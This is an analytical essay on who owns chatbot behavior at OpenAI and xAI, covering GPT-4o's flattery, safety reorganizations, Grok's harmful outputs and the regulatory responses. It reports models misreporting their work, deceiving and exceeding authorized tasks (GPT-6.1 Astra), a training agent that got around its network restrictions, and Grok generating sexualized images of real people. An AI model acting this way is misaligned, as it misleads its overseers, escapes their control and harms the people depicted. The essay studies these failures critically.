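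A literal version of the rule, in which any objection delays a launch, would cause many needless delays. In the invented example about vibe checks, reviewers objected to 35 of every 100 updates, and 27 of those objections were wrong. A company that makes five updates a year would delay about two of them. If it made 30, it would delay ten or eleven, about eight of them needlessly. OpenAI has been releasing updates faster. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint's commentary on OpenAI's 2026 reorganization, quotes a memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that "release cycles have come down greatly". As releases become more frequent, the same rule causes more delays each year, and the temptation to treat objections as merely something to consider grows.

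In the same post, OpenAI also left itself an alternative to blocking a launch. It wrote that its tests would not catch everything, and that for subtle problems such as changes in tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems". That is true, but the same reasoning supports launching when testers only have a feeling that something is off.

### The Model Behavior team and the expert council

Three months later, the Model Behavior team, whose members had given the warning in April, got a new manager. According to a write-up on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Chen's August 2025 memo had the team report to Max Schwarzer, who led Post Training. The write-up is a weak source, but it agrees with TechCrunch on the main facts of the move. Joanne Jang, the team's founding leader, left the team to start a new project within OpenAI.

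The advantage of the move was that the Model Behavior team, now inside Post Training, could question a reward signal before anyone trained a model on it. In April, the team had apparently reviewed HH only after it was finished and had already beaten its rivals with users. Now, if somebody proposed adding thumbs ratings, the researchers could ask how those ratings would change an answer about a cereal cafe.

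The disadvantage is that Schwarzer's group made the models, so researchers who thought a model was too flattering would have to persuade their own manager to hold back his group's work. OpenAI had promised in May that qualitative judgments could block a launch, and in August it moved the people best known for making those judgments into the group whose work they judged. That doesn't break the promise, since OpenAI never said that Model Behavior would have the power to block launches, but nobody announced who would.

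It's unclear whether the April failure contributed to the move. GPT-5 also replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and some users complained that the new model was cold, so OpenAI had more than one reason to bring its personality specialists closer to training.

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published on October 14, introduces a council of researchers who will advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for instance when it developed parental controls. ICT&Health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the council has eight members and that OpenAI formed it in response to growing criticism of the harm AI advice might do, especially to young people. Citing Ars Technica, it notes that none of the eight specialized in suicide prevention, although a lawsuit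 had linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide.

The council therefore seems to have been a response to the mental health cases of 2025 more than to the update that OpenAI withdrew in April. Both involved a chatbot that agreed too readily with vulnerable people, but the lawsuits and press reports would have put OpenAI under pressure even without HH. The council has no authority over launches. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* says the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions while OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". That division is reasonable, because outside psychologists could hardly answer for a company's product, but it means the council could warn OpenAI about another HH and have no more power to stop it than Model Behavior had.

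### Safety teams join research

In July 2026, OpenAI made a larger change. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that all the company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis.

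Chen's reason was that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". The Next Web attributes the quote to a memo to staff, while Engadget attributes it to a statement to Wired. He also wrote that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models much more often.

The April 2025 failure supports Chen's argument. Training produced the flattery, and the safety tests that could have blocked the launch didn't check for it. A safety researcher involved from the start might have asked for a sycophancy test before anyone built HH. On the decision to launch, the critics described by The Next Web argue that a safety team inside the research organization has less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately.

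Which side is right depends on how much trouble early involvement prevents and how many objections a shared manager discourages. In the earlier example, the reviewers objected to 8 of 10 faulty updates and 27 of 90 sound ones, so they missed two faulty updates in every 100. Suppose that after a merger they object only when they are sure, and so object to 5 of the 10 faulty updates and 5 of the 90 sound ones. Half of their objections would then be right, up from 23%, and the company would delay 10 launches instead of 35. Managers would notice both improvements within months. But the reviewers would miss five faulty updates instead of two. If they still caught only half, their earlier work with the trainers would have to cut the number of faulty updates from ten to four to bring the number missed back down to two.

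Nobody outside OpenAI has figures like these. If the safety teams object less often from now on, the reason could be better models or reviewers who are less willing to speak up.

The critics' distrust also comes from OpenAI's record. By The Next Web's count, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organization under a research leader. It had dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team had ended that October when its leader resigned, and it had dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four departures that were public by mid-August: Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, former head of mission alignment Joshua Achiam, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. OpenAI denies a report that it then disbanded its Preparedness team. It told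 The Next Web that its leaders on cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all report to Jain.

These departures matter for the May 2025 promise because OpenAI had not made any position responsible for keeping it, so its survival depended on people who remembered why the company had made it. Jang, who had explained the flattery to users, had moved to another project. Heidecke, who had run safety systems, the team most likely to handle the new approval, had now left.

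OpenAI has merged other teams into its main research group as well. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company later moved its robotics researchers under Chen too, because it thought its general models could handle robotics without a separate organization. At the time, Altman was telling employees to give up "side quests". The merger of safety and research fits this pattern, and Chen's stated reasons for it concern the pace of training. Neither explanation involves GPT-4o. The merger came after the sycophancy failure, but no one has shown that the failure caused it.

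A formal reporting line may also matter less at OpenAI than who holds the job. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, in the newsletter Obsolete, cites a former senior employee who said that for a time Aleksander Madry was the only person in a safety job there with any real power. Madry led Preparedness until OpenAI reassigned him in 2024, and he left the company in May 2026. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he agreed in October to return and work on safety with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, though neither man announced a formal title. He may well have more influence than most people with a title, but that influence would end if he left.

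Reviewers from outside the company would be more independent than either arrangement. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. An outsider can't settle who is right, but the firings could make other employees more careful about what they tell outside reviewers.

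### The release that OpenAI stopped

Two months after the merger, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or reporting its work to the user.

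Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. Jain told the Journal that it is difficult to keep a model within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

This is close to what OpenAI had promised in May 2025. Deception was on its list of blocking concerns, and the company gave up real improvements because of it. The case also resembles HH in that a model that never stops to ask permission, and reports success whether or not it succeeded, may please a user who sees only the report. Williams and colleagues' small model had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. User ratings would probably not have exposed the problem, and OpenAI did not wait for users to find it.

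The decision also weakens the strongest version of the critics' argument. OpenAI stopped the release and had its head of safety explain why, even though Jain's teams reported to a research executive by then. The press reports don't identify who made the final decision, so they don't show whether Jain could have stopped the launch if Glaese or Chen had disagreed.

Withholding a release was also unusually easy that month. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on September 20, when an agent that OpenAI was training on a different model got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Releasing an agent known to exceed its authority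 only days after that incident would have been hard to defend. Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old, so the delay hurt OpenAI less than withholding a long-awaited model would have.

No report connects the decision to the May 2025 promise, and OpenAI may have relied on the alignment tests it had since introduced for Astra. The harder half of the promise was to stop a launch because of a qualitative judgment when the numbers look good. Here OpenAI had test results showing that the model had become worse, which is much stronger evidence than a tester's sense that a model feels slightly off.

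The Preparedness Framework concerns what a model can do. According to Infobae, OpenAI had earlier delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and launch while it strengthened its protections, because that model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, so that decision is a better test of the 2025 promise, even though the behavior was very different from flattery.

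The record is less encouraging on how the chatbot behaves with ordinary users. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant and the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna despite their lower mental health scores, and the Luna update came out within weeks of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI published the lower scores, keeping its promise to disclose known limitations. The May 2025 rule doesn't require every new version to be at least as good as the last one, but without a published minimum score, outsiders can't tell whether the rule played any part in either launch.

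It makes sense to be stricter with agents, because an agent that uses outside services without permission can do damage within minutes, including to people who never used it. A slightly worse answer to a distressed person may do no harm, and a clinician might not agree that it was worse. But HH also looked like the second kind of problem, because OpenAI had expected it to be a subtle update.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, has left the company after three and a half years. In October 2026, he wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought it needed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He criticized its reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing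 systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. A spokesperson answered that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

GPT-6.1 Astra supports the spokesperson's account, at least for that launch. Robinson's essay is mainly about more capable systems and the risk of losing control of them, so it is only indirect evidence about personality and tone. But in May 2025, OpenAI had defended using the practice he objected to for problems of personality and tone, in the same post that promised to block launches over them.

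## What xAI promised and whether it held

Google and OpenAI responded to their failures mostly with new launch rules and new managers, while xAI made promises about how it would run Grok. It made three after Grok's "white genocide" answers in May 2025 and two more after its antisemitic posts in July. The July failure began 54 days after the edit that led to the first three promises, so xAI had fewer than 54 days to carry them out.

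| Promise | What outsiders could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May: publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub | The wording and date of each published change | xAI published prompts, but Willison couldn't find the line that it blamed in July |
| May: let no employee change the prompt without review | Almost nothing, because the reviews are internal | In July a code update gave the bot extra instructions without changing the prompt files |
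| May: monitor Grok's answers around the clock | How quickly xAI reacted to bad answers | In July xAI began investigating the morning after the update, which stayed live for 16 hours |
| July: remove the retired instructions | Only Grok's later answers | The failures that followed took other forms |
| July: rework the system around those instructions | Only Grok's later answers | xAI said it had tested the repair on the July threads, but published no results |

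xAI kept the first promise best. Because of it, outsiders could date the edits of the July 4 weekend and read the correction of July 15. But they could see only what xAI chose to publish. xAI also released companion chatbots in 2025, including Ani, an anime character in a black dress. The Washington Post obtained the companions' instructions from the source code of Grok's website, which suggests that the public record did not include them at the time. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, quote the text for Ani, which told the chatbot to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from users and to be possessive of them. OpenAI was soon testing its models for encouraging this kind of attachment.

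Nobody outside xAI can see its reviews, so it is hard to tell whether the company kept its promise to review every prompt change. The most informative case is the lines about media bias and "politically incorrect" claims that xAI added over the July 4 weekend. Either nobody reviewed them, and xAI broke its promise within about seven weeks, or a reviewer approved an instruction that xAI deleted days later. The promise did not cover the software that brought in the retired instructions.

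xAI's monitoring had mixed results in July. The company says it noticed the bad answers itself, but Grok kept replying for hours afterwards. The people watching Grok may have been unable to turn it off themselves, or they may have hoped for a quick fix. A monitoring team is much less useful if it has to find an executive before it can act, and xAI has not said what authority its team had.

### Risk owners without names

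xAI's clearest public statement about ownership is in its Risk Management Framework, the document that sets out how it handles serious risks from its models. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it intended to designate "risk owners", who would be responsible for reducing Grok's risks before they caused harm. It gave the example of one owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

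The company planned to update the draft within three months. Dataconomy (2025) reported in May that xAI had missed its own May 10 deadline. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a public safety report, according to Fortune (2025), although it had agreed at a summit in Seoul the year before to be transparent about its risk assessments. The finished framework is dated August 20.

In that version, xAI (2025) wrote that "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners", which is weaker than saying it has designated them. xAI also removed the example of one owner per area and named no person, job title or team. It has revised the passage twice since.

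| Version | What risk owners do | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 draft | Reduce Grok's risks before they cause harm | Unnamed, but with one per area as an example |
| August 2025 | Reduce identified risks | Not stated |
| December 2025 | Also audit whether staff follow the framework, and watch for critical incidents | Not stated |
| June 2026 | Reduce identified risks and watch for critical incidents | Not stated |

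The December text, which xAI (2025) wrote to comply with a new California law on transparency in advanced AI, was the most demanding of the four because it required risk owners to check periodically that colleagues were following the rules. The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) drops that duty and refers instead to legal and compliance reviews. However, it widens the conditions for a release. xAI must now judge that every risk it has identified is acceptable before it makes a model public, whereas in August 2025 it set pass marks on only two tests, one for dishonesty and one for dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. The 2026 text gives no pass marks.

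A company can make ownership clear without naming an employee by publishing the risk owner's job title and what that person has the authority to stop. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a risk owner was on duty on July 8, or whether anyone at xAI counted antisemitic posts as a risk that needed an owner.

These incidents may well have had no owner at xAI. The company's August 2025 framework covers malicious use and loss of control, especially events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it leaves out most of the harm that chatbots do to ordinary people through what they say.

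xAI's framework treats model behavior only as a possible sign that a model could escape human control. It cites OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and says xAI uses a sycophancy test that Anthropic introduced, but it sets no pass mark for that test. It does set one for dishonesty, using MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI will release a model if it is dishonest less than half the time. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger the pass mark is supposed to address. Still, xAI published a number, which OpenAI has not done for emotional reliance or mental health.

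Six weeks after Grok called itself MechaHitler, xAI wrote in the same framework that its models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings. Few people who had read the posts would be persuaded if xAI blamed the July incident on faulty instructions and said the underlying model was sound, because they had only seen Grok run with its instructions.

The framework lists system prompts among xAI's safeguards but sets no rule about who may edit them. xAI's most important promise of May 2025 is therefore missing from the document where an employee or regulator would look for it. In the June 2026 version, xAI promises to restrict access to its systems in general, which may cover prompts.

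### Two or three people

Siddiqui and her colleagues at the Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously. Two people told them that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The xAI team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior leaders were responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior, and three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving.

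With so few people, keeping a promise of review or constant monitoring depends on engineers who have other work. Covering one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. xAI may have staffed its monitoring from other teams, and probably had to.

xAI's human data team also oversaw hundreds of "AI tutors", who label answers for use in training. The team's instructions changed in 2025. xAI had told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer it had dropped that caution, according to two of the Post's sources, and one person who worked on the image generator was told that labeling AI nudes was fine. Applicants for the labeling work had to say whether they were comfortable with explicit material.

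The Post's sources connect this to a drive for popularity. Musk returned to xAI's offices in May 2025 and championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok. OpenAI was tracking how often users came back. Both measures rise when a chatbot is hard to leave, but OpenAI says its chatbot's flattery was an accident, while xAI's companions ran on written instructions to keep people talking. One instruction was to toss in a fun question or a random story whenever a conversation stalled.

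### The "undressing" images

In December 2025 xAI built its image editing tools into X. The "edit image" button appeared just before Christmas, according to *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă" oameni*, an AFP story carried by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Anyone with an account could pick a photo on X and ask Grok to change it. Users asked it to put real women in string bikinis or sexual poses, and some asked for the same with children.

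The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

The Post does not explain how the center reached these estimates, which depend on how it chose images, what it counted as sexualized and how it judged age from a picture. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the smaller figure as a minimum and calls all the images child sexual abuse material. That goes further than the center's estimate as the Post reports it, because "appeared to show" is a judgment about age and the law on such material varies by country. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. He and the center could both be right, because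 an image can be sexualized without showing a naked person.

Even if the estimate is several times too high, the images would have been easy to find. About one sexualized image in 130 appeared to show a child. A reviewer who looked at 300 of the sexualized images at random would have had about a 90% chance of seeing at least one that did (1 − (129/130)^300 ≈ 0.90). This harm was much more common than the rare harms that an A/B test can miss, and xAI had said that it was watching Grok's public posts on X.

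The company also had plenty of warning. Dataconomy mentioned in May 2025 that Grok would remove clothing from photos of women on request. In June a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views. The worker on the image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with what users were posting. Two people said X's safety teams repeatedly warned management in meetings and messages that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

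X's filters found child abuse material mainly by comparing each image with a database of known ones, which wouldn't include a picture Grok had just made. Only xAI could fix this, by making Grok refuse the request or by checking the picture before it went out. But X's safety staff found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact.

X and xAI had merged in March 2025, and Musk ran both. At Google, putting the app and model teams under one manager looked like a sensible remedy after the Gemini failure. At xAI, shared ownership did not even give people a named person to contact. The Post's sources say warnings went to management and had no effect, though a different manager might have blocked the feature in response.

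This is only partly an ownership gap. X's safety staff were responsible for preventing illegal images but couldn't change the tool that made them, while xAI's small safety team could perhaps have influenced the tool but was looking for cyberweapons. A clear contact at xAI would have narrowed that gap. But xAI had also deliberately relaxed its rules on sexual material, and its managers knew what could go wrong. X's staff had named the harm and the likely victims, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only a feeling that HH was off.

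After the complaints, X's Safety account wrote that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes cause something unexpected, but asking in plain words for a bikini is not hacking. Users share the blame for what they ask for, but they did not decide to connect the editing tool to the photos of everyone on X.

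The company first restricted image generation to paying accounts, which critics described as selling the abusive feature. Later in January, X said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. This follows from Musk's stated principle that Grok obeys the law of each country or state, so the law where the user is located determines what Grok may generate. The Post found that people in the United States could still make such images in the app. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok kept producing sexualized images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

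In its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), dated January 22, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after testing it in the app, on the website and on X. The group criticized Grok's answers, age checks and content moderation.

Meanwhile, Grok's average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than on the same days in December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower, and it entered the top ten free apps on Apple's App Store. Some of that growth may have come from newer models or publicity. But a company that judged January by seconds of use would have had little reason to think anything had gone wrong.

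### Investigations in Europe, Britain and the United States

Days after the center published its estimates, the European Commission announced an investigation of X. It is examining whether the deployment of Grok on X broke the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to identify and limit the risks they create. Vergnolle writes that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok. If so, X's risk assessments, the law's main preventive step, did not cover the addition of an image generator to one of the world's largest social networks.

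The investigation was still open in early December 2026. The EU had fined X €120 million under the same law in late 2025, but for a separate matter and before the images spread. It accepted X's proposed remedies the following July, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports. *Soziale Medien*, from the German newspaper site inSüdthüringen, lists that fine and two against Chinese online retailers as the only penalties under the act so far. The Commission has told critics of its pace that its decisions must survive in court.

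Lawmakers moved faster than the investigators. The EU revised its AI rules to ban systems that digitally undress people without their consent, and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only needed to enforce the one it had.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January 2026. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In an October update, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X moderated what they reported. Ofcom said it would now decide whether X had complied with the law. If it thinks X has not, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision.

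The British investigation has changed both X and Grok. Ofcom found that some accounts without an age check could still see pornography on X, and X closed the loophole. CNA reports that the renamed company, SpaceXAI, stopped UK users of the separate Grok app from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content, and barred companions such as Ani from having sexually explicit conversations. Ofcom got these limits in less than a year, whereas X's safety staff had been unable to find the right team.

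California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI and sent the company a cease-and-desist demand. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, reports that Arizona's attorney general is investigating whether Grok's outputs broke state laws on child abuse imagery and intimate deepfakes, and that federal agencies were still using Grok.

Regulators have divided the matter between X and xAI, much as the companies did. Ofcom and the Commission are investigating X, which showed people the images, while California sent its demand to xAI, which built the tool that made them. Both companies now belong to the same parent, so the division has less effect on the money than on what a regulator can order. An order to X could improve reporting and moderation but wouldn't by itself retrain Grok.

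### The 2026 reorganization and Devin Kim's lawsuit

That parent is SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which acquired the combined AI and social media business in February 2026. Jimmy Ba, the xAI cofounder who had supervised much of the technical work, left the same month and returned to the University of Toronto. Former staff described safety at xAI as "a dead org". The Post reported that the company was by then recruiting for its safety team, including for a job building models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Both accounts can be true, since xAI would have to hire if its safety team had emptied.

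The most detailed inside account of xAI comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in April 2024 and is now suing the company. He filed his complaint in the Superior Court in Santa Clara County, California, on June 9, and his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, published it as *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). Its claims are all allegations. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reported that they had not been tested in court and that neither xAI nor SpaceX had immediately responded to requests for comment. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* also found no formal comment from either company.

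Kim says he led xAI's research tools from December 2024, reported to Ba, and repeatedly complained to him about how little the company spent on safety. He alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and said that AI would "kill us all anyway". In June 2025, Kim and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside safety advisor, began studying Grok's political bias and its treatment of racial groups. Kim says he warned Ba about the early results, and that Ba resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4 before its release in July.

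If that is right, someone at xAI was studying the model's bias weeks before Grok praised Hitler, and his manager knew. That wouldn't mean Kim had predicted the failure, because a study of how a model treats racial groups wouldn't necessarily show how retired instructions would affect the bot on X.

Kim also disputes xAI's claim that an accidental code update caused the July incident. He blames "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to overcome a possible bias in the Grok 4 models. The complaint does not quote those instructions, date them or name their author. His account fits the deliberate edits of the July 4 weekend fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the bot got so much worse after the update on the night of July 7. Nor does it explain how a correction for Grok 4 would have affected the public bot on July 8, a day before Musk presented that model. Kim may know more than the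 complaint includes, but his account only adds a reason for the weekend's edits and does not change the evidence for the retired instructions.

After July, Kim says, he moved full-time to the safety team and found that the latest model discriminated systematically because of its initial training. In August he sent a report on this to xAI's legal department. On September 12 he updated Musk, who told him Ba had been unable to name a single rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models. On September 15, the week Kim planned to present his work to xAI's leaders, Ba told him the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. Kim alleges that most of the safety team left afterwards, which could mean two people if the team had only two or three members.

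xAI's framework, less than four weeks old at the time, promised that employees could report concerns about the company's failure to follow it, "with protections from retaliation". Whether the promise covered Kim is arguable even on his own facts. He reported openly, the promise describes anonymous reports, and racial bias was not one of the risks that the framework was mainly about.

Kim's complaint presents Musk as wanting proper safety tests that Ba failed to carry out, while the Post's sources describe him as the person pushing for more engagement and looser limits on sexual material. Kim's lawyers have a motive for their version, because an employee who was trying to carry out the owner's instructions makes a sympathetic plaintiff. The Post's anonymous sources may also have grievances. It is also possible that Musk wanted tests for bias and bioweapons while welcoming sexual images that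 other companies would have blocked.

On either account, Musk had the authority to settle the matter. Kim says that he wrote to Musk the night he was fired, asking to come back and continue the work, and that Musk did not reply.

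## Deciding who should own model behavior

The main objection to treating these failures as organizational problems is that clearer ownership would not have prevented them if the person in charge wanted the result, or heard a warning and went ahead anyway. At xAI, for example, Musk could have settled any dispute about how Grok should behave. The objection holds for only some of the cases.

### Unassigned risks, overruled warnings and leaders' preferences

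Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes several ways a risk can be effectively unassigned at an AI company. Nobody may be responsible for it, two teams may each assume that the other is handling it, or the person responsible may lack the expertise, information or time.

A warning is overruled when someone notices the fault and tells a person with the power to act, who goes ahead anyway. A leader's preference explains a failure when the leader wanted the behavior or something likely to produce it.

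A company can fix an unassigned risk by giving someone the job and the means to do it. To keep warnings from being overruled, it needs a rule for what decision-makers must do when they receive one. Only someone a leader can't overrule, such as a regulator or a court, can check that leader's preferences.

| Case | Label that fits best | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people | Unassigned risk | Brin blamed poor testing, which also fits testers who had the job and did it badly |
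| GPT-4o's flattery | Overruled warning | The person who approved HH may have heard only that it felt "off" |
| Grok, February 2025 | Unassigned risk | xAI may have had a review rule that the employee ignored |
| Grok, May 2025 | None of them | xAI has not named the person or explained the motive |
| Grok, July 4 weekend | Leader's preference | No source shows who wrote or approved the new lines |
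| Grok, July 7 update | Unassigned risk | xAI has not said who reviews the code that feeds the bot |
| Grok's "undressing" images | Overruled warning and leader's preference | Only unnamed sources describe the warnings |

The May edit doesn't fit any of the labels because xAI says it had assigned reviewers and someone bypassed them. If a senior person ordered the edit, it would count as a leader's preference.

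The objection is strongest for the July 4 weekend. Even if xAI had assigned a reviewer to every line of Grok's prompt, that reviewer would still have worked for Musk, who had publicly complained about Grok's answers. It is nearly as strong for the undressing images, because X's safety staff had reportedly warned management about what could happen. It is weak for the February edit, because a colleague assigned to review the line would probably have asked why Grok should ignore sources critical of its owner.

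It is less clear whether the objection applies to HH. Someone at OpenAI chose to launch it, which suggests that it does, but no rule required that person to answer the testers' doubts. A different structure would have changed what the person knew and had to do before launching. The decision might still have been the same, because the users' ratings would have been just as tempting.

The investigators of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, faced a similar objection. Foam had struck the shuttle during launch, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that managers had decided the strike was a maintenance problem long before any analysis began. The board looked beyond the managers, arguing that many investigations go wrong by finding the part that broke and the person closest to it, then fixing the part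 and replacing or retraining the person.

It found that the team assessing the debris was well led and had the right expertise, but had a "fuzzy" charter and little direct connection to the managers running the mission. Model Behavior was in a very similar position in April 2025.

NASA's history also shows how little creating a new office can achieve. After the Challenger accident of 1986, a commission told the agency to set up a safety office with direct authority and independence from its programs. NASA created the office, but its head never got direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on other programs for money. Congress's auditors criticized this in 1990, and the Columbia board found the same problem in 2003. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board concluded that this did not reflect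 reality.

### A responsibility table for the April 2025 update

The same check is possible for HH. The table lists the parts of the GPT-4o update and the people or teams that public sources connect with each one. A blank cell means no source names anyone.

| Part of the update | Who changed it | Who tested it | Who could stop it | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal from thumbs ratings | | | | OpenAI as a company; Joanne Jang |
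| Changes to memory and data | | | | OpenAI as a company |
| The merged model, HH | | Model Behavior, by hand | | OpenAI as a company; Altman; Jang |
| System message at launch | | | | Aidan McLaughlin |

Eleven of the sixteen cells are blank, including the whole column for who could stop the update, while the column for who answered afterwards is full. OpenAI wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility" but did not say who within the company was responsible. Turley is the most likely person to have been able to stop the update, but that is a guess, so the column is left blank.

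OpenAI presumably knows the missing names, so the blanks don't prove that nobody had these jobs. They show only that an outsider can't check.

A company that wanted to avoid another HH would fill in such a table before launch. In the row for the thumbs signal, it would name the engineer who set the weight and the researcher who compared flattering and candid answers under the new reward. In the row for the system message, it would name whoever reran the tests with the message in place. In each row, the last two columns should contain the same name, because someone who can stop a change and will have to explain it publicly has a good reason to read the objections.

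### Dividing the work inside a company

One option is to let the product team decide how the chatbot behaves, as long as each version passes a fixed set of safety tests. OpenAI worked roughly like this in spring 2025. Most questions about behavior, such as how long a recipe should be, have nothing to do with safety. The product team also knows what users ask for and can correct a mistake the same day. This arrangement also fits the "three lines of defense" model that Schuett borrows from banking and other industries. The people who build a product are the first line and manage its risks. A second line of risk and legal specialists supports and challenges them, and a third line of internal auditors reports to the board.

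Product ownership of model behavior fails on any fault that passes the safety tests and pleases users. Schuett cites critics who found that people in the first line of defense have historically had incentives to choose profit over lower risk. An outsider can recognize this failure when complaints pile up while every internal metric looks good. For example, users preferred HH in its A/B test, and Grok's downloads rose while people were using it to undress strangers in images.

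Behavior specialists can instead work inside post-training, as they have at OpenAI since August 2025. They can question a reward signal early, but their manager runs the work they judge. Schuett's critics describe the same problem in banks, where second-line staff were too close to profit-seeking colleagues and adopted their attitude to risk.

This failure is hard to see from outside, but staff departures can provide some evidence. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. His team studied long-term risks, not ChatGPT's tone, so his complaint is only indirect evidence about model behavior. Stronger evidence would be former staff describing specific doubts that are missing from the launch record.

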